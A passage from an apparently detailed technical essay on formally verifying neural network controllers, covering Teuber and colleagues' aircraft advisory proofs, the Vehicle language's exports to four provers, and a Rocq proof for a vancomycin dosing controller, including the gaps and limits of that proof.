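*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from the flight and works back to the network, as the car proof does. It studies a related set of networks that advise climbing or descending instead of turning. Jeannin and colleagues had already used differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, to prove that any controller that obeys certain rules avoids collision. Teuber and colleagues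 turned those rules into a network property, which requires that, in every state the existing proof allows, the network choose an advisory the rules permit.

They checked the networks for intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds until a near collision. There were eight cases, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The cases following "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each took about 20 minutes to check. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, the tool listed every region of counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 of them, in four to five and a half hours. In one example, the advisory changed from a climb to a strong descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

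The two safe results exclude any "clear of conflict" advisories the networks give, and a less thorough search found counterexamples even in these two cases when the intruder was climbing or descending. The system can also switch from a safe network to an unsafe one at the next step, so two safe cases out of eight don't show that the whole system is safe.

A general and sound theorem justifies combining the solver's result with the KeYmaera X proof on paper, but a person still has to make sure that both tools use the same property, units and rescaling. Vehicle automates much of that work for properties its solvers can handle, though it would not catch a wrong unit.

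### Non-linear properties

Marabou could not handle the property that Teuber and colleagues needed, because its constraints are linear. In their simplest example, a car approaches another from behind. A car closing at speed v and braking at rate B needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing, so the safety condition contains v², which linear constraints cannot express.

One remedy is to replace the curve with straight lines that enclose slightly more than the real set of safe states. If the network behaves correctly throughout the larger set, the result also holds for the real set. But the solver may find a mistake in one of the added states, which the proof never needed to cover. For the "do not climb" network, Teuber and colleagues found that the approximation produced only false counterexamples, which they removed with an exact check. None of the network's nodes switches within a region around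 each counterexample, so the network reduces to a linear formula there. The exact check then involves only the network's few inputs instead of its 270 nodes.

Non-linear properties from physical systems also tend to contain many "or" conditions. Expanding all of them in the aircraft property could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but the method used needed about 19,000.

In 2024 Teuber and colleagues wrote that Vehicle could import only linear properties, which limited its use for realistic physical systems. By August 2026 the language supported non-linear specifications. However, Daggitt and colleagues reported that existing non-linear solvers were not yet compatible with VNN-LIB 2.0, the query format that Vehicle requires, so they left the field's standard benchmark problems out of the Vehicle paper. Even a compatible solver might not be enough for ACAS Xu's turns. The method of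 Teuber and colleagues handles polynomials, so someone would first have to replace the sines and cosines with polynomial bounds.

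## A drug-dosing controller: a continuous system proved in Rocq

Daggitt and colleagues switched from Agda to Rocq to get the real numbers that their 2026 drug-dosing proof needs for exponentials, logarithms and derivatives. An ACAS Xu proof would also need real numbers, for sines and cosines.

Vehicle's developers had chosen Agda as its first prover mainly because they knew it well. Agda's standard library has no standard definition of the real numbers, no differential equations and no tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Vehicle's companion library for Agda adds only very basic tensors, and filling the other gaps would have been a serious project. Since a Vehicle specification is not tied to one prover, it was easier to export it to a prover that already had the mathematics.

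### Four provers

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) presented the exports to the four provers in which they had proved the car theorem at a functional programming conference in August 2026. Adding a new prover requires a translator, written in Haskell inside Vehicle, and a small library in the prover's language. The table gives their sizes in lines of code.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
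|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Tensors available beforehand | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sizes can be part of types | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the verification cache | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Daggitt estimates that supporting a new prover takes 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines of prover code. This fits the first three provers if someone else has already written the tensor code, as was the case for Isabelle. Even Imandra's total is small compared with the 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 lines of Python that all four provers share, which connect Vehicle to training libraries and verifiers.

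Vehicle's exports to Imandra, Isabelle and Rocq treat an unproved network property differently. In Imandra it becomes an axiom about a function whose body is hidden from the prover. In Isabelle it becomes an assumption inside a locale, a named context that a proof must enter to use the assumption, so a false property could not affect unrelated theorems. The Isabelle export has no link to the cache, so users must check for themselves that the exported file is up to date. According to the Vehicle manual, a property in Rocq is a plain axiom by default, but becomes a lemma checked against the cache if the user supplies one. The dosing interface printed in the 2026 paper has plain axioms, so anyone building on it should export it again with the cache.

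### One dose and its peak

The device gives repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Each time, a neural network calculates the dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. The theorem covers every instant, unlike the car theorem, which covers only discrete steps.

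The model treats the body as a single, well-mixed compartment of volume V. The body absorbs the drug at a rate set by a constant ka and eliminates it at a rate set by ke. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D · ka / (V · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, and then falls. At the peak the derivative is zero, so ka·e^(−ka·t) = ke·e^(−ke·t), which gives the peak time

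t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke).

The peak time does not depend on the dose, and the peak height is proportional to the dose. This makes the case manageable for Marabou, because once ka, ke and V are fixed, the exponentials at t* are constants and the network property is linear in the concentration and the dose. The aircraft properties were harder because their non-linear terms contained the network's inputs.

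The network property ψ is that, for every concentration c between zero and the limit, c plus the peak of the dose the network outputs is at most the limit.

### The induction over doses

The drug concentration depends on every earlier dose, whereas the car's next state depends only on its current one. The Rocq model therefore keeps the whole list of doses, and the proof uses induction on the length of that list.

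1. With no doses, the concentration is zero.
2. Suppose the limit holds for the first n doses, and the device now gives another. Up to that moment the new dose has had no effect, so the hypothesis still applies.
3. After that moment, every earlier dose is past its peak. Their combined concentration can only fall, so it stays at or below c, its value when the device gave the new dose.
4. The new dose adds at most its peak. The total is therefore at most c plus that peak, which ψ keeps within the limit.

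Doses must be at least one peak time apart because of step 3. If the device gave two doses a moment apart, the network would receive a concentration near zero both times. It could allow a full dose each time, and the total concentration would peak at nearly twice the limit. Vehicle cannot check the spacing because t* may be irrational, so the Rocq proof has to do it.

The paper's appendix uses ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, V = 10, a limit of 30 and a gap of 2 between doses. The concentration from a dose peaks after ln(4.5/3.5) ≈ 0.251, so the gap is about eight times as long as it needs to be. Each unit of drug adds 0.45 × (0.41495 − 0.32274) ≈ 0.0415 to the concentration at its peak. If a patient's concentration is 20 when a dose is due, it can rise by another 10, and ψ allows about 241 units.

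This is cautious, because ψ adds the old concentration at the moment of the dose to the new dose's peak a quarter of a time unit later. By then the body has eliminated much of the old drug. If the body had already absorbed all of the old drug, the patient at 20 would reach only about 21.4 after a dose of 241 units, and reaching 30 would take about 490 units. A tighter ψ would permit larger doses, but it would have to follow the combined curve of the old and new drug, and the argument in steps 3 and 4 would no longer be enough.

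### The network and the proof

Marabou cannot use the exact exponentials, so the specification bounds the first between 0.4149 and 0.415 and the second between 0.3227 and 0.3228. It then uses whichever combination of these bounds gives the higher peak. Rocq's CoqInterval library, which computes rigorous bounds on real expressions, proves that the true values lie in those ranges. Overestimating the peak lowers the permitted dose for the patient at 20 by about a quarter of a unit.

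The team built a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes to show that some network could satisfy the specification. They trained it through Vehicle, which they had not done for the car. Daggitt describes one scheme for scoring a network against its specification during training, in which 0 means true and 1 means false. The score of an "or" is the product of its two parts' scores, so one true part makes the whole true. The score of an "and" is the sum of the two scores minus their product. Parts scoring 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.1 for "or" and 0.6 for "and". Training of this kind uses sample inputs and proves nothing about the inputs in between, so the team still had to verify the finished network, which they did with Marabou.

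The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses some 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries, including about 25 lemmas on derivatives. The team had to prove one missing lemma themselves, that the maximum of two functions is differentiable wherever both functions are differentiable and their values differ. They needed it because the formula for a dose gives a negative number for times before the dose, so the model takes the larger of the formula and zero. Their proof of the lemma is now part of the MathComp Analysis library. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the Rocq proof as a whole is the first of its kind about a continuous system in a general-purpose prover.

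Proofs like this are getting much easier to write. Anthropic reports that in 2026, dozens of agents running its model Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line, machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the prover Lean. Those agents had a published proof to follow and a statement that mathematicians had long agreed on. But for a dosing proof, someone still has to choose a model of the body and a suitable ψ, and take responsibility for both.

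### A gap at the limit

Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the team changed the specification to avoid them. The car's ψ used "less than", so its negation used "at least", which Marabou accepts. The dosing controller's ψ uses "at most", so its negation needs the strict "greater than". Changing ψ to "less than" would not work, because a patient already at 30 would then need a negative dose.

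The exported specification therefore splits the range at 99% of the limit. Up to 29.7, the concentration plus the new peak must be less than 30. From 29.7 to 30, the dose must be less than 0.001. Every dose must also be greater than zero. The table compares the largest doses that ψ and the exported conditions allow.

| Concentration when the dose is due | ψ allows at most | Exported conditions allow less than |
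|---|---|---|
| 0 | 723.0 | 722.3 |
| 20 | 241.0 | 240.8 |
| 29.8 | 4.82 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the exported conditions are weaker than ψ. Under ψ, a patient at exactly 30 must receive no dose, but the conditions as printed require some positive dose below 0.001. Such a dose could raise the concentration by up to 0.001 × 0.0415, or about 0.00004. A footnote describes the altered properties as sufficient for the main theorem, but by this calculation they are slightly too weak, unless the Rocq model handles tiny doses separately. Making the dosing software treat any dose below 0.001 as zero would fix this.

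The excess is medically meaningless, and with the appendix's values it could not occur in a patient who starts with none of the drug. The largest first dose that ψ allows peaks at 30, but two time units later only about 0.26 of that is left, so such a patient would be nowhere near 30 when the next dose was due. Still, a proof assistant is supposed to detect this kind of mismatch, and Rocq can do so only if the final proof derives ψ from the exported axioms instead of assuming it.

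### From the model to a patient

The fast elimination also means the doses in this example hardly overlap. In practice, doctors usually give vancomycin again while a substantial part of the previous dose is still in the blood. The induction covers that case too, provided the doses are at least one peak time apart, but the constants would have to come from real patients.

A more serious limitation is that the proof uses the same ka, ke and V for every patient. The network receives the patient's age and weight, but in the proof these don't affect how the body handles the drug. Suppose a patient has half the assumed volume and starts with no drug. A dose of 720 units, which the verified conditions allow, would raise the concentration to about 60. To cover a range of patients, ψ would have to hold for every plausible combination of constants, and the permitted doses would have to be reduced to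 what is safe for the patient most at risk.

The shape of the curve is also doubtful for this drug, because the formula describes a dose that the body absorbs gradually, such as an injection into muscle. Hospitals normally give vancomycin for serious infections as a slow infusion into a vein, and the concentration rises until the infusion stops. The theorem also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, whereas the car theorem allowed for a noisy sensor. The drug theorem applies only within the specification's ranges, such as a weight of 50 to 100 and a temperature of 36.5 to 40.

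The theorem also doesn't show that the treatment works. A network that gave every patient 0.0005 units would satisfy all three exported conditions without curing anyone. The team assumed that training would produce good doses. In June 2026 Daggitt listed the drug-delivery system among Vehicle's "real world uses". That description is generous, because the network was trained on simulated patients to show that its specification could be met.
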